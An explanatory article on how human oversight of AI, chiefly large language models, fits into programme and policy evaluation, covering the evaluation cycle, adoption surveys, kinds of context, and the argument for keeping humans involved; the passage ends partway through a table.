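# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI analysis in programme and policy evaluation

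## Programme evaluation and what AI now does in it

Programme evaluation is the systematic assessment of what a programme or policy achieved, for whom, why, and how good those results are. Governments, aid agencies and foundations commission evaluations of job schemes, vaccination drives, school reforms and research grants to learn what to change and to account for the money. Programme evaluation is different from the testing of AI models, which computer scientists also call evaluation.

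Practitioners gave almost 300 different definitions of evaluation in a survey by the polling firm Ipsos on the state of evaluation in the UK, according to Triple Line's *Is the Role of Evaluators Changing?* (2026). Some definitions were about learning and accountability, others about judgement or rigorous method. The questions evaluators ask vary less. An impact evaluation establishes whether a programme had its intended effects, to what extent, how and why, according to the UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*. Evaluators usually add "for whom" and "under what circumstances", because an average can hide that a programme helped one group and did nothing for another.

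The commissioner of an evaluation is the body that orders and pays for it. In aid, this is often a special unit inside a ministry or agency. Of the 49 units that answered a survey for the OECD's *Evaluation Systems in Development Co‑operation 2023* (2023), 46 prepare evaluation plans. Outside consultants do much of the work. They read the files, interview staff, officials and participants, and often run a survey. According to *AI Is Revolutionizing Everything. Why Do Evaluations Still Look the Same?* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, a handful of well-chosen conversations usually yields most of the analytical insight.

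### The evaluation cycle

Suppose an agriculture ministry has trained maize farmers in two districts, one on a plain near a market town and one in the hills, and a donor wants to know whether to pay for a second round.

The evaluation starts with design. The team and the donor agree on the questions and write down how the training should have worked: farmers attend, learn to space and fertilise their maize, do so at home, harvest more and sell the surplus. Evaluators call this chain a theory of change, and each link in it can fail. The resulting plan lists, for every question, the evidence that would answer it and the people who could supply it.

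The team then collects data by surveying trained and untrained households, interviewing farmers, trainers and traders, copying the attendance registers and walking some fields. It returns with a dataset, recordings, transcripts (many of them translated) and notes.

During analysis, the team turns this material into findings. It estimates the effect of the training by comparing the harvests of trained farmers with those of similar untrained farmers. It also codes the interviews, labelling passages with themes from a list, such as "cost of fertiliser" or "trainer spoke another language", so that it can compare or count them. The team then triangulates, testing each finding against sources or methods that could show it to be wrong. If hill farmers say they now use fertiliser but the only dealer in the hills has sold almost none, the finding that they adopted the method is in doubt, and the team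 has to work out why the sources disagree.

Synthesis combines the remaining findings into an overall conclusion. For example, the team might find that yields rose on the plain, mostly among farmers who own their land, and hardly changed in the hills. Whether that makes the programme a good one depends partly on how much weight the poorer district should get, which data can't settle. The team then writes a report with recommendations. In follow-up, the ministry responds, and someone checks a year or two later whether it did what it promised.

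Real evaluations loop back through these stages, and sources that report where AI is used divide the cycle differently. *Navigating AI & Digitalization in M&E* (Glandon, 2026) is a working draft for the Global Evaluation Initiative, a partnership that supports monitoring and evaluation (M&E). It follows the life of the programme from understanding the situation to assessing results, so "design" means designing the farmer training. Most surveys of evaluators use "design" to mean designing the study of that training, so figures for AI use "in design" from the two kinds of source are not comparable.

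### Classifiers, satellites and language models

Glandon rightly complains that the profession talks about "AI" as one thing. At least three technologies are in use, and they need different data and fail in different ways.

Older text classifiers learn from passages that people have labelled, then assign each new passage to one of a fixed set of categories. They do not generate text. In 2021, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) began building AIDA, which relies largely on such methods to pick out findings, conclusions and recommendations from more than 6,500 evaluation reports (Bajraktari, 2025, *Scoping Study on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Climate Change Evaluations*). The UN's internal oversight office used related software to sort and map the events in 31,800 daily situation reports from Western Sahara.

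Satellite image analysis works on pixels. Glandon's example is a rural electrification programme, where the brightness of villages at night can serve as a proxy for economic activity. It can be measured more often and in finer geographical detail than a household survey allows. For the maize farmers, the analysis might estimate how green each field was in March, but someone would still have to check on the ground what was growing there.

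A large language model (LLM), the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is an AI system that is trained on text and produces text in response to instructions and supplied documents. Bajraktari, writing for evaluators, describes its basic operation as predicting the next word. If an evaluator supplies forty transcripts and the instruction "list the reasons why farmers stopped attending", the software puts both in the model's input. The model then generates the answer a word or part of a word at a time, and each choice depends on the whole input and what it has written so far. The transcripts make an answer that agrees with them far more likely, but the model does not look up the reasons as a database would, and it can produce a reason that no farmer gave.

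LLMs use this one mechanism to translate interviews, propose themes, code passages and draft chapters, which is why they have spread in evaluation, a field that relies on documents. They also behave in ways that surprise people used to spreadsheets. Jacob (2026) points out in *Beyond the Hype* that two evaluators who give ChatGPT the same report and instruction can get summaries that differ in emphasis and even in the key messages. A model also does not keep learning once it is in use, so correcting a wrongly coded passage may improve the rest of that session but does not change the underlying model.

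An LLM can take in only so much text at once, and an evaluation office may hold thousands of reports. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. The system cuts the documents into short passages and turns each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same to the question, picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and gives only those to the LLM with the instruction to answer from them. The answer can then cite the passages so that readers can check it.

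This arrangement can miss relevant evidence. If a hill farmer said "in May the road was under water" and never mentioned the training, a search for reasons for dropping out may miss the remark. The model cannot use what the search did not return, and its answer will read just as smoothly without it. In newer set-ups, the LLM can also run searches or calculations itself. Oxford Policy Management's *UK Perspectives on Program Evaluations and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the common term "agents" for these LLMs with access to tools.

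### How many evaluators use AI, and for what

The available surveys cover small or neighbouring groups, and none has a representative sample of programme evaluators.

Bajraktari's study, commissioned by four international climate funds, comes closest to a survey of the evaluation profession. In July and August 2024 she approached about 50 evaluation experts, chosen because they were likely to have tried AI. Of the 32 who replied, 32% had used it, though the study describes this once as "significant use" and once as use in any form, so the figure's meaning is unclear. The most common tasks were synthesising existing evidence (41%) and analysing and coding text (35%); 29% had used AI to synthesise evaluation results, and only 6% to design a survey. These task figures rest on very few people. The percentages are consistent with 17 answers, which is more than the number of respondents who reported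 using AI. Bajraktari called her findings "of temporary value", and new models have been released in the two years since.

By spring 2026, AI use was common among policy researchers. The *2026 AI Survey* (2026) by the Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management (APPAM), an American scholarly body, collected 322 responses between 29 April and 20 May. In the past year, 84% of respondents had used a general-purpose assistant for research or policy analysis; 65% used AI tools at least weekly, and 12% had used none. In APPAM's *AI Survey Questions and Results*, the share who rated AI for a task, whether as useful or useless, was 67% for literature reviews, 64% for programming, 57% for data analysis and 46% for qualitative or text analysis.

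Most of these respondents are not professional evaluators. More than half work at large research universities, 5% are consultants and 3% work on international development, though 46% count applied policy analysis or evaluation among their methods. APPAM recruited them through social media, its newsletter and an email from its president, which probably favoured people interested in the subject. A larger survey by the AI company Anthropic nevertheless had similar results. Of the 1,260 social scientists it questioned in February and March 2026, more than 80% had tried chatbots in their research and 20% had adopted coding agents (PolicyViz, 2026).

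AI use has probably grown, but the difference between 32% and 84% does not measure that growth because the two surveys asked different people different questions. In *Where is Generative AI and MERL Now?*, Raftree (2026) describes an interviewee whose organisation found Microsoft's Copilot hardly worth the effort in July 2025. Some months later, the interviewee was excited by what it could do with documents. Raftree nevertheless places many organisations at a "curious" stage.

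Mistrust slows evaluators' adoption of AI. The OECD's *AI for development evaluation* (2025) cites a 2024 survey of aid agencies' evaluation network in which mistrust was a major barrier, and 80% of APPAM's respondents named accuracy, reliability or usefulness among their barriers. Any count of users may also be too low because of what Jacob describes as "shadow AI", the undeclared use of these tools to summarise documents or draft reports. Jacob attributes it to embarrassment more than to bad intent.

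There are fewer published accounts of AI use in actual evaluations than the surveys suggest. Nafizah, Salihu and Jibril (2025) reviewed them in *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation*, written for UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British public research funder, through the Innovation and Research Caucus. They first used Elicit, an AI literature tool, to find relevant articles. It returned 50, of which they cited ten; many of the others discussed what AI might do in future. They then turned to English-language agency reports, consultancy papers and blogs, and did not claim to be exhaustive.

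Few case studies compared AI with human effort. The evidence was better for scanning large bodies of text for emerging issues, screening grant proposals for eligibility, monitoring, summarising long documents, and analysing data. Most uses were still experimental, and the reviewers found little on using AI to design evaluations. *Using AI in Evaluation* (Salihu, Nafizah and Jibril, 2025) followed in December with interviews of evaluators in consultancies, government and universities, to compare the published evidence with practice.

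Practitioners apparently use AI to plan studies without anyone writing up how well it works. Half of those who answered Bajraktari's question about evaluation phases had used AI in design. *Best practices for AI across the evaluation lifecycle* (Soldà and Keenan, 2026), written after a workshop of 25 practitioners at Bond, the British network of development charities, lists design and planning among the strongest applications.

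Organisations mostly disclose using AI to handle documents. Bajraktari reports that staff at the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, had ChatGPT answer ten evaluation questions from 14 supervision reports and a mid-term review, which took 42 minutes. The OECD's *Enhancing evidence use with AI* describes a project in which the UN's system-wide evaluation office tried using AI to extract, classify and synthesise evidence from evaluation reports across the whole organisation. Examples in *AI's role in evaluation*, by the consultancy Itad, include analysing hundreds of grant proposals for the Wellcome Trust and nearly 450 grantee reports and interviews from African organisations. When Bajraktari spoke to UNICEF's evaluation office in 2024, it was mining old reports with classifiers and avoiding generative models altogether.

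The fullest collection of cases is *From Algorithms to Evidence*, an open-access book edited by Kerry Bruce, Valentine Gandhi and Steffen Bohni Nielsen, with 34 chapters and about 30 field cases from organisations ranging from the World Bank to a neighbourhood charity in Minneapolis. In one chapter, Hailemichael Taye Beyene uses ChatGPT to help narrow 22 possible explanations to ten for a study of poverty across sub-Saharan Africa, but the evaluator decides whether to keep or drop each one. That division of labour is typical. Montrosse-Moorhead and David went through the case chapters and found AI concentrated in descriptive and analytic tasks and essentially absent from evaluative judgement, according to Weitzenegger's (2026) review, also titled *From Algorithms to Evidence*.

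Their finding shows where the contributors chose to use the tools, but not how well the tools would have made judgements, because hardly any contributors used them for that. Glandon expects this division of work to last because, in principle, AI is suited to recognising patterns across large bodies of data but not to weighing competing values, with the thematic analysis of interviews somewhere in between.

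Human involvement became a question because an LLM can sound equally confident whether or not the source supports what it writes, and because a commissioner may extend or close a programme based on the text. The UK Evaluation Society's *AI in Evaluation* therefore includes "Human Control" among its four principles, and other evaluation bodies ask for a human in the loop, a person who must act on an AI output before it counts as part of the evaluation. Their usual reason is that AI lacks contextual judgement, meaning that it cannot reliably decide how to interpret a piece of evidence, or how much weight to give it, in a particular setting.

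## What context and contextual judgement mean

Context here means the facts, relations and meanings of a setting that the right reading of a piece of evidence depends on. The University of Mississippi's *Context, context, context…* (2025), which opens with a list of evaluators' stock phrases about context, defines it more broadly as the settings of programmes, policies and evaluations. That definition covers nearly everything, so it is too broad for a team deciding what to leave to an AI.

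### Five kinds of context

Suppose a maize farmer in the hills tells the interviewer, "We did it the way they showed us." A coder would probably label this as adoption of the new method. Whether the label is right could depend on any of five things.

One kind of context is the surrounding text. If the interviewer had just asked about plant spacing, the farmer may not have been talking about fertiliser. Anyone with the whole transcript can check this.

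Documented facts about the setting can also change the interpretation. The ministry's files might show that trainers gave out free fertiliser in the first season and stopped in the second, so the farmer may have followed the method for only one year. Someone has to know that this information matters and retrieve it.

Context also includes local knowledge that nobody wrote down. The whole village may know that "they" are the farmer's cousins, who run the demonstration plot and teach their own version of the method.

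People's interests and power relations also affect what they say. If the trainer draws up next year's list for subsidised seed, the farmer has a reason to report following the training. Such power relations can have a long history. Alkin, Vo and Christie (2025), in *What Are the Sociopolitical and Community Contexts of the Program?*, include colonisation, discrimination and economic inequality among the forces that affect a programme and its evaluation.

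Finally, the people affected may have their own idea of success. The donor counts the surplus that farmers sell, but the farmer may care more about having maize left in the lean months before the harvest, and may see the method as a failure even though sales went up.

These kinds of context overlap because some are places to look for information, such as the transcript, the files and people's memories, while others are subjects that information can be about, such as power and ideas of success. Evidence of the trainer's control over the seed list might appear two pages later in the transcript, in a register of complaints, or only in village talk. AI can therefore sometimes deal with power as well as facts, depending largely on whether the power relation left a trace in the material that the team supplied.

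### Context in evaluation theory

Realist evaluation, which Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley set out in a 1997 book, gives context a precise role in the formula "context + mechanism = outcome". Pawson and Tilley explained in *Realist Evaluation* (2004) that a programme doesn't change people by itself. It offers resources, and people decide what to do with them. The mechanism is this process of interpreting the offer and acting on it. Context means the surrounding conditions that allow the mechanism to operate or prevent it from operating. In the wrong context the mechanism may produce nothing, so the plus sign does not mean ordinary addition.

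Pawson and Tilley give the example of a scheme to reduce burglary by permanently marking household goods, which deters burglars who believe that someone could trace the goods to them. They say the scheme works better if many homes take part, burglars have few other targets, the community is small enough to make tracing plausible, and publicity persuades burglars that the risk has gone up. Even then, it works only for a limited time. The marks may deter a burglar in a village that meets these conditions, but they would do little in a large city where one home in fifty has joined and he can try next door. An evaluator who visited only one of these places and reported that marking works, or that it doesn't, would mislead people in the other.

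BetterEvaluation's *Realist evaluation* explains that a realist analysis ends in a set of statements that each link a context, a mechanism and an outcome. Pawson and Tilley warn that "Context must not be confused with locality", and they regard age, sex, ethnicity and class as rough indicators at best. One example is the finding that maize yields rose mostly among farmers who own their land. A tenant who may lose the field next year has little reason to spend money on its soil. If that explains the pattern, the relevant context is insecure tenancy, and results may have been poor in the hills because more farmers there rent. A dataset that records each farmer's district but not their tenancy doesn't contain that context, however good the analyst or the software.

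Realist evaluators disagree about what context is. Greenhalgh and Manzano (2021), in *Understanding ‘context’ in realist evaluation and synthesis*, examined 40 realist studies and found that only 18 defined context. They chose the studies for their variety, so the share across the field may differ. Some authors treated context as a set of observable things, such as places and people, that help or block a programme. Others treated it as relations and rules that shape how people reason and that the programme itself can alter. For example, Pawson and Tilley tell of young people who worked out how new town-centre cameras operated, then staged fights in front of them to waste police time.

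This disagreement affects what a team can do with an LLM. The team can list observable features of the context in the prompt. But if context consists of shifting relations, a list written at the design stage may be out of date by the time the interviews start, and someone has to keep checking what has changed.

How much context an evaluation needs depends on its question. Mercer and Lacey (2021), in *A brief introduction to realist evaluation*, advise against the realist approach when a commissioner is interested only in the net effect. A donor can get the average gain in yield across both districts from a sound comparison without learning why tenants held back, but needs that explanation to decide where to run the second round.

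Realists study the context that explains a programme's effects. The American evaluator Debra Rog also included the circumstances of the evaluation itself. Rog (2012), in *When background becomes foreground*, complained that evaluators often think of context only when the work goes wrong or the findings are hard to interpret. Harris, Alderman and Staheli (2025), in *The forgotten contexts of evaluation*, set out the five areas of her framework, which are easy to apply to the maize training:

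- The problem: why yields were low in the first place.
- The intervention: how the training came about, who runs it and whom it serves.
- The broader environment: maize prices, the state of the roads, an approaching election.
- The evaluation: the team's budget, its time and its ties to the ministry.
- Decision-making: who will use the findings, and for what.

Alderman's own research shows why decision-making belongs on the list. She studied three national teaching initiatives in Australian universities that all closed at the end of their first cycle, even though evaluators had judged them successful. When she considered the politics, she found that the closures had nothing to do with the initiatives' quality. New national leaders had changed the sector's direction. Nobody could have learned this from the evaluations alone, with or without AI.

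Jody Fitzpatrick, who edited the journal issue on context in which Rog's article appeared, traced the interest in decision-makers to earlier writers on evaluation. With Rog and Ross Conner, she also developed the framework into a procedure, which they call context assessment in *A first step forward* (Conner, Fitzpatrick and Rog, 2012). The topics of its guiding questions include a programme's stage and the characteristics of the people it serves. Harris and colleagues found little other guidance on how to locate the relevant context, so they borrowed tools from business. They also added a sixth area, the "action context", for the period after an evaluation when staff redesign the programme.

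These writers describe people, not AI, losing context. Rog's complaint was about evaluators, and Harris and colleagues describe government teams whose staff moved so often that many may not have known what problem their programme was meant to solve. A fair test of AI would compare it with evaluation as people actually practise it.

### Tacit knowledge, reckoning and judgement

Some local knowledge is unwritten only because nobody took the trouble to record it. The cousins' demonstration plot would fit in one line of a field note. Other knowledge is hard to put into words at all. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. People recognise a face without being able to say how, and an experienced interviewer may sense that a polite answer was a refusal. A post on AEA365, the blog of the American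 Evaluation Association, concludes that an evaluation team needs a local evaluator because context is often subtle and hard to articulate.

Economists later used Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge to explain why some work is hard to automate, because a programmer cannot write down rules that the expert cannot state. This argument is weaker for LLMs, which learn from examples and can translate an interview even though no one has written out all the rules of translation. But they still need the examples, so a model cannot learn the signs of a polite refusal in one valley if no text or recording contains any trace of them. Tacit knowledge is now a stronger reason to worry that a model lacks information than to think that software can never acquire a skill.

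The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith raised a deeper objection in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which separates reckoning from judgement. Reckoning is calculation with representations of the world, however skilful, by a system with no commitment to whether those representations are true. Smith describes judgement as deliberation "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and appropriate to its situation, in a passage quoted in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell. A system capable of judgement would have to tell appearance from reality and care about the difference. Smith thought nothing mattered to the computers of his day. He feared that people would rely on reckoning where a situation called for judgement, and that they would come to expect no more than reckoning of one another. Mitchell believes no one has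 yet begun to work out how to build judgement into AI.

Smith set a high standard for judgement, and people often fail to meet it. An analyst who copies "adoption was high" from one report into the next, without asking whether anyone saw the fertiliser, is only reckoning, so involving a human does not guarantee judgement. Smith's distinction also does not predict how often an AI will misread an interview. A system to which nothing matters might code forty transcripts better or worse than a committed evaluator, and finding out would require comparing their work.

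*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws a similar contrast for LLMs. On this account, a model's "judgment" is a prediction of likely words, while a person's is a commitment that can put relationships and livelihoods at risk. The point about prediction has limited force, because how a sentence was produced does not settle whether it is true. The point about commitment is harder to answer, because an evaluator who condemns a good programme can lose her reputation and may have to face the people who depended on it, while a model has no reputation or livelihood to lose.

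### Three failures and their remedies

Someone who complains that AI lacks contextual judgement may mean that it lacks information, that it fails to use information it has, or that it lacks standing.

Information is missing when nobody supplied it to the system. To check whether missing information caused an error, a team can give a competent person exactly the same material. If that person also gets it wrong, a newer model is unlikely to help, and neither will a reviewer at head office who has the same file. The team needs a field note, another document, a call to the interviewer or a local colleague to read the draft. An LLM can help somewhat by listing the facts that would change the reading of a passage, but someone still has to find them.

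Information goes unused when the team supplied it but the output does not reflect it. A competent person with the same files would have read the evidence correctly. The search step may have failed to retrieve the relevant passage, or the instruction may have asked only about benefits. The model may have given a phrase its usual meaning when the rest of the transcript pointed to an unusual one. Better search, a clearer instruction, a different model or a check against the source can help. Teams can measure how often this happens, though the rate for one model may not hold for its successor. They should also measure this for their human coders, who overlook information they were given too.

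A system lacks standing when it has no right to settle a question, even if it has the relevant facts and uses them properly. People usually have standing because they answer to those affected by a decision or were chosen by them. In the maize evaluation, an LLM could work out the overall result for any weight the team gives to the poorer hill district, and could draft a case for each weight. Neither more data nor a better model would give it the right to choose between them. Someone with a mandate, perhaps the ministry, the donor or a panel of farmers, needs to choose the weight and record the reasons. Once they have decided that each hill household counts double, software can apply the rule, because only arithmetic remains.

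Being human does not give an evaluator the right to decide what other people should want either. A consultant on a six-week contract, for example, has little more right than the software to decide this for hill farmers.

### The official in the room

Suppose a villager tells an interviewer that the training was excellent and that everyone has benefited. A local official who helps decide who gets subsidised seed stands next to the villager throughout. The transcript contains only the questions and answers.

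An LLM and an analyst in the capital who has read every word with care both code the passage as strong support for the programme. They make the same mistake because the transcript doesn't mention that an official was present throughout the interview. The interviewer would not have made it, because she was there. If she had noted the official's presence at the top of the page, the analyst and the LLM would both have had a chance to code the passage correctly.

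Without the note, neither a suspicious reader nor an LLM could tell this villager from a neighbour who said the same words alone in her field, and an evaluator needs to know which of the two to believe. Pawson and Tilley observe that people in interviews try to respond to what they think interests the interviewer, which is a reason to treat all praise with some caution. A reader or an LLM could give that general warning without the note, but it would apply equally to both villagers.

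Now suppose the villager adds, "The chairman here can tell you, he got us the seed." This hints that the chairman was in the room. If the LLM still codes the passage as strong support and an experienced coder marks it as doubtful, the LLM has failed to use evidence in the transcript. The hint does not prove the praise was false. The villager may have meant it, and "here" may mean the village rather than the room. A good analysis would record the praise, note that an official was probably present, and give the passage little weight until others say the same in private.

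A team can test for this by preparing two versions of each transcript in a set, one with such a hint and one without, and comparing how much the hint changes the LLM's reading and that of the team's own coders. If both respond in much the same way, the team has no reason to say that the LLM misses such hints. If the LLM ignores them, the team knows what to fix or check by hand.

Sometimes an earlier step removes the hint. The villager may have switched to a more respectful form of address when the official came over, but the English translation may have only "you". Everyone who works from the English text then lacks information that the translator had. To diagnose the failure, a reviewer has to trace the evidence back to the point where the information was lost, which means looking further back than the English text.

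The last variation concerns who has standing to decide. The villager says that the training was worthwhile because the official now comes to village meetings and listens. Other people confirm this in private, and nobody doubts it. But the programme's theory of change was about maize, so someone has to decide whether a better relationship with the authorities should count in the programme's favour, and whether it would make up for poor yields. An LLM may be able to set out the considerations on each side, but the decision belongs to people who can be held accountable for it, and the villagers have a strong claim to be among them.

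### The culturally responsive critique

In culturally responsive evaluation, the culture of the people a programme serves is central to what evaluators ask and how they interpret the answers. Chouinard (2026), who teaches this approach at the University of Victoria in Canada, worries that generative AI lacks "contextual, cultural and interpretive reasoning". She considers the technology positivist, meaning that it reflects the view that findings are facts for a neutral observer to collect. Interpretive evaluators instead believe that they construct knowledge together with the people they study. Future Care Capital's *How to use AI in innovation evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can "flatten context", amplifying dominant narratives and playing down the experience of marginalised people. Neither source includes measurements. Chouinard was introducing a series of essays by her students, and Future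 Care Capital was explaining how it uses AI in the evaluations it offers to clients.

The critique is that all three failures occur, and each needs a separate answer. Suppose three of forty hill farmers say the training shamed them because a young trainer corrected elders in public, and the LLM summarises this as "some concerns about delivery". This is flattening, because the meaning was in the transcripts but was lost in the summary. A team can count how many points raised by only a few people remain in the summary. It can do the same for summaries by human analysts, who may also file a rare remark under a broad label.

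If the farmers spoke of shame in an idiom that rarely appears in print, the problem is probably missing information. The model's training data may have included too few examples for it to learn what the idiom means, and an analyst from the capital may not know it either. Chouinard's question about who is included in, and who is left out of, the making and content of AI applies here. The quickest remedy is a reader who knows the idiom. Over time, more text in the language could help, if its speakers are willing to provide it.

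Chouinard's concern for epistemic justice, by which she means who gets to know things and how, is about standing. Wits University's *Glocal 2026*, a summary of discussions among African evaluators in June 2026, reports a warning that is also about standing. The evaluators described "algorithmic tokenism", in which communities appear in the data but have no part in interpreting it or in the decisions that follow. A team could partly answer the charge of positivism by asking an LLM for several readings of a passage, but the LLM's account of how an elder might see the matter would still not be the elder's own.

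Even a report that described the farmers' shame perfectly would not meet this objection, because the farmers would still have no say in whether public humiliation counts against a programme that raised yields. They would also have no say if an outside evaluator checked every line of the AI's work. Putting a human in the loop meets the objection only if the farmers, or people they accept as their representatives, are among those who decide.

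## The argument for keeping humans involved, premise by premise

Evaluation bodies usually state the case for human involvement in a sentence or two. Written out step by step, it looks like this:

1. A sound finding depends on context.
2. AI lacks some of that context or does not use it reliably.
3. People on the evaluation team have the context or can get it.
4. If people take part in a stage, they will correct what AI gets wrong there.

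Therefore, people must take part in every stage.

The conclusion goes further than the premises. Premises 2 to 4 may hold at one stage of an evaluation and fail at another, and they support human involvement only where all three hold. If software adds up the maize programme's attendance registers without error, people have nothing to correct. If the only reviewer of the coding is an analyst in the capital who has the same transcripts as the LLM, she may also lack the context it is missing. A reviewer who knows the villages well but has ten minutes to approve forty coded interviews will probably correct very little.

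Even a stage is too large a unit for deciding where to involve people, because each one contains many tasks. Glandon separates routine tasks such as transcription and data cleaning, where people mainly verify accuracy, from tasks such as coding, where an LLM makes suggestions and a person interprets them. It can be hard to tell in advance which kind a task is. For example, converting harvests from bags to kilograms seems routine but can depend on location. If a bag holds 90 kilograms on the plain and 50 in the hills, an LLM that uses 90 for both will overstate every hill harvest by 80%. A team therefore has to identify which tasks depend on context before it decides where to involve people.

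### The EvalforEarth discussions of 2026

EvalforEarth, an online community of evaluators who work on food security, agriculture and the environment, held a panel in June 2026 during the Global Evaluation Initiative's annual Glocal Evaluation Week. Participants agreed with the argument's full conclusion, that "human oversight remains essential throughout the evaluation cycle", according to the organisers' summary in *Evidence We can Trust*. They also discussed bias, data protection and the use of AI with vulnerable groups. The summary includes no test of an AI system and no account of which errors people would correct at which stage, so it shows what these evaluators believe but not whether they are right.

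The announcement of another session, EvalforEarth's *Doing More with Less while Not Losing Trust*, was more selective. The speakers came from the evaluation offices of UN agencies and international environmental funds. According to the announcement, AI adds most value when it frees people for "judgment, ethics, and contextual interpretation", and least when it replaces core evaluative functions or makes it unclear who is accountable. The organisers wanted professional standards to define where AI is appropriate. This position fits the premises better because it allows for tasks that need little human attention.

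Weitzenegger, a member of the community, summarised its recent webinars and guidance in *AI and Evaluation* (2026), on the blog Monitoring & Evaluation & Learning. He found a consistent message that evaluators must stay responsible for judgement, validation, ethics and the interpretation of context. He also described a community blog post from 2026 with six lessons from exchanges between agencies. One was that AI can shift evaluators' effort "from mechanics to meaning". The post also warned that AI could exclude local voices and widen the gap between organisations that can afford these tools and those that cannot. Agreement among people who attend the same webinars is weak evidence for premise 2, but it shows how widely they share the conclusion.

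### The strong and weak forms of premise 2

The strong form of premise 2 is that AI cannot have contextual judgement, and the weak form is that present systems do not show it reliably.

*5 Key Takeaways from Session 2* (2026), from the consultancy The 4th Wheel, makes the plainest strong claim, that "context cannot be automated", and reports it as a recurring theme of the firm's own webinar that June. Glandon makes a strong claim about a narrower set of questions, arguing that what matters and why "cannot be derived from data alone regardless of how much data is available". But he thinks an LLM may sometimes code interviews more consistently than a team of people working under time pressure.

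Glandon's narrower claim still groups two different tasks, weighing competing values and interpreting findings in light of local politics and culture. More data could well settle a question about local politics, such as whether the trainer controls the seed list, but it would not settle a question of values, such as how much the hill district should count.

Official evaluation offices mostly make the weak claim. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group warns in *Balancing Innovation and Rigor* that LLMs "do not always provide appropriate or veracious responses", and therefore wants evaluators to validate the output before they use it. *Quality first*, also from the group, warns that AI will give promotional material the same weight as triangulated evidence unless evaluators curate the sources and test the prompts. Both warnings come with a remedy, which implies that the group does not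 consider the failure permanent. The OECD post on development evaluation similarly says that AI tools for finding evidence overlook research from the Global South and handle non-Western languages poorly, and it calls for neglected groups to help develop better ones.

The difference between the two forms matters because premise 4 is about errors. If "cannot" means what Brian Cantwell Smith meant, that nothing matters to a computer however good its answers are, then an LLM could code all forty transcripts correctly and still lack judgement. A reviewer would have nothing to correct. If "cannot" means that AI will always misread some kinds of evidence, it is a prediction about future systems, which no test of today's models can establish. The argument needs neither version, because a team has a reason to involve people if the LLM it uses now misreads enough transcripts.

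### The objection from AI progress

The weak claim can go out of date, and for some tasks it may already have. It takes months to test a model on evaluation work, write up the results and publish them. Most published tests in evaluation used models that developers have since replaced.

Newer systems can also take in far more background. An hour-long interview runs to perhaps 8,000 words, so forty come to 320,000. The model behind the first version of ChatGPT, released in late 2022, could handle about 3,000 words at a time, including its own answer, so it couldn't read a whole transcript at once. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in 2024, could handle about 700,000 words, enough for all forty transcripts plus the ministry's files and the trainers' reports. When evaluators saw an early model miss the context of a remark, the cause may have been that it received the transcript in pieces.

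Practitioners expect further change. In *Human-in-the-loop evaluations* (Jasper, Powell and colleagues), the abstract for a roundtable in May 2026, four consultants promised to describe how they use AI, including agents, in evaluations and where advances might change what it can do. The abstract contains no results, so it shows only that people who use these tools every week do not regard the tools' limits as fixed. Jonathan Kuhn-Patrick, who leads the UK Evaluation Society's working group on AI, hopes that people will have much less checking to do as AI develops, but he says in *The five stages of AI adoption* that "we are not there yet".

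The objection is a good reason to distrust old test results, but it does not show that new models have passed the same tests. A model that can take in every document may still overlook the one that matters. A team can find out only by testing the model it plans to use on the kind of material that model will receive. A team that reports that "AI misses local context" should say which model it tested, when, and what it gave the model to read, so that readers can judge whether the finding still applies.

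### Context that nobody recorded

Defenders of premise 2 can reply that a better model alone cannot supply a fact that nobody wrote down. In *AI did not replace us (yet)—but we need an upgrade*, Patrizia Cocca (2026), who leads communications at the Global Evaluation Initiative, gives the examples of why a community distrusts an institution and how broken promises will affect the way people receive a new finding. Cocca writes that this knowledge comes from relationships and that AI "does not, on its own, have access" to it. Similarly, according to the OECD post, tools built on written Western-language sources have difficulty capturing oral evidence, which is vital for including indigenous knowledge.

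This reply holds however much models improve, but people often conclude more from it than it supports. The words "on its own" matter because a field note can supply the missing fact, as it would have for the official in the room. The reply is therefore a strong argument for having people in the villages who notice and record things, but a weak one for adding a reviewer at head office.

However, some context has to stay out of the files. A farmer might tell the interviewer in confidence that the official takes a share of the seed. If she writes this down, someone could trace it to the farmer, and if she puts it into a commercial AI service, she may break her promise or the law. She can still use what she knows when the team decides how much weight to give the praise from that village. Here the reply does support human involvement in analysis, because the interviewer has relevant knowledge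 that she should not give to the system. But it supports involving her in particular, and her contract may have ended by the time the team does the analysis.

AI may also collect some of the missing context itself, by texting or phoning people with follow-up questions. Whether a farmer would tell a chatbot about the seed probably depends on who runs the chatbot and who might see the reply, as it would with a human stranger.

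### Which humans premise 3 needs

Premise 3 is weaker than it looks, because evaluators are often outsiders too. The evaluation office of the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD) had 22 staff in 2023, 11 of them evaluators, according to the United Nations Evaluation Group's profile *International Fund for Agricultural Development*. They assess projects, country programmes and whole regions with outside consultants. Eleven people cannot know the villages in every country where IFAD lends, so the local knowledge has to come from the consultants and the people they meet. A consultant who spends six weeks in a country and works through an interpreter may miss the same things as an LLM that reads the translated transcripts.

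The premise includes people who "can get" the context, and this helps. A puzzled consultant can ring the interviewer or go back to the village. Someone may trust her enough to tell her what they would not put in an email. But she can do this only if the budget pays for it. If the contract gives her two days at her desk to review the AI's coding, she can't get the context in practice.

The people who do have it are often outside the evaluation team. The consultancy The 4th Wheel points out in *Evaluation, Evidence and Trust in the Age of AI* (2026) that human judgement includes that of community members and frontline workers as well as experts. EvalforEarth's panel similarly proposed that more of the people affected should help to interpret the evidence. In the maize evaluation, each possible reviewer would bring different knowledge and have different reasons for missing an error or leaving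 it uncorrected.

| Person | What this person may know that the transcripts omit | Why an error may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewer | Who was in the room and where the farmer hesitated | She may have left before the team codes the interviews |
| Translator | The tone and the forms of address in the original | He may see single interviews but never the findings |
| Farmer | What the training was like and who controls the seed | He may fear the official, or know only his own village |
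| Trainer | What changed between the seasons | She may want the programme to continue |
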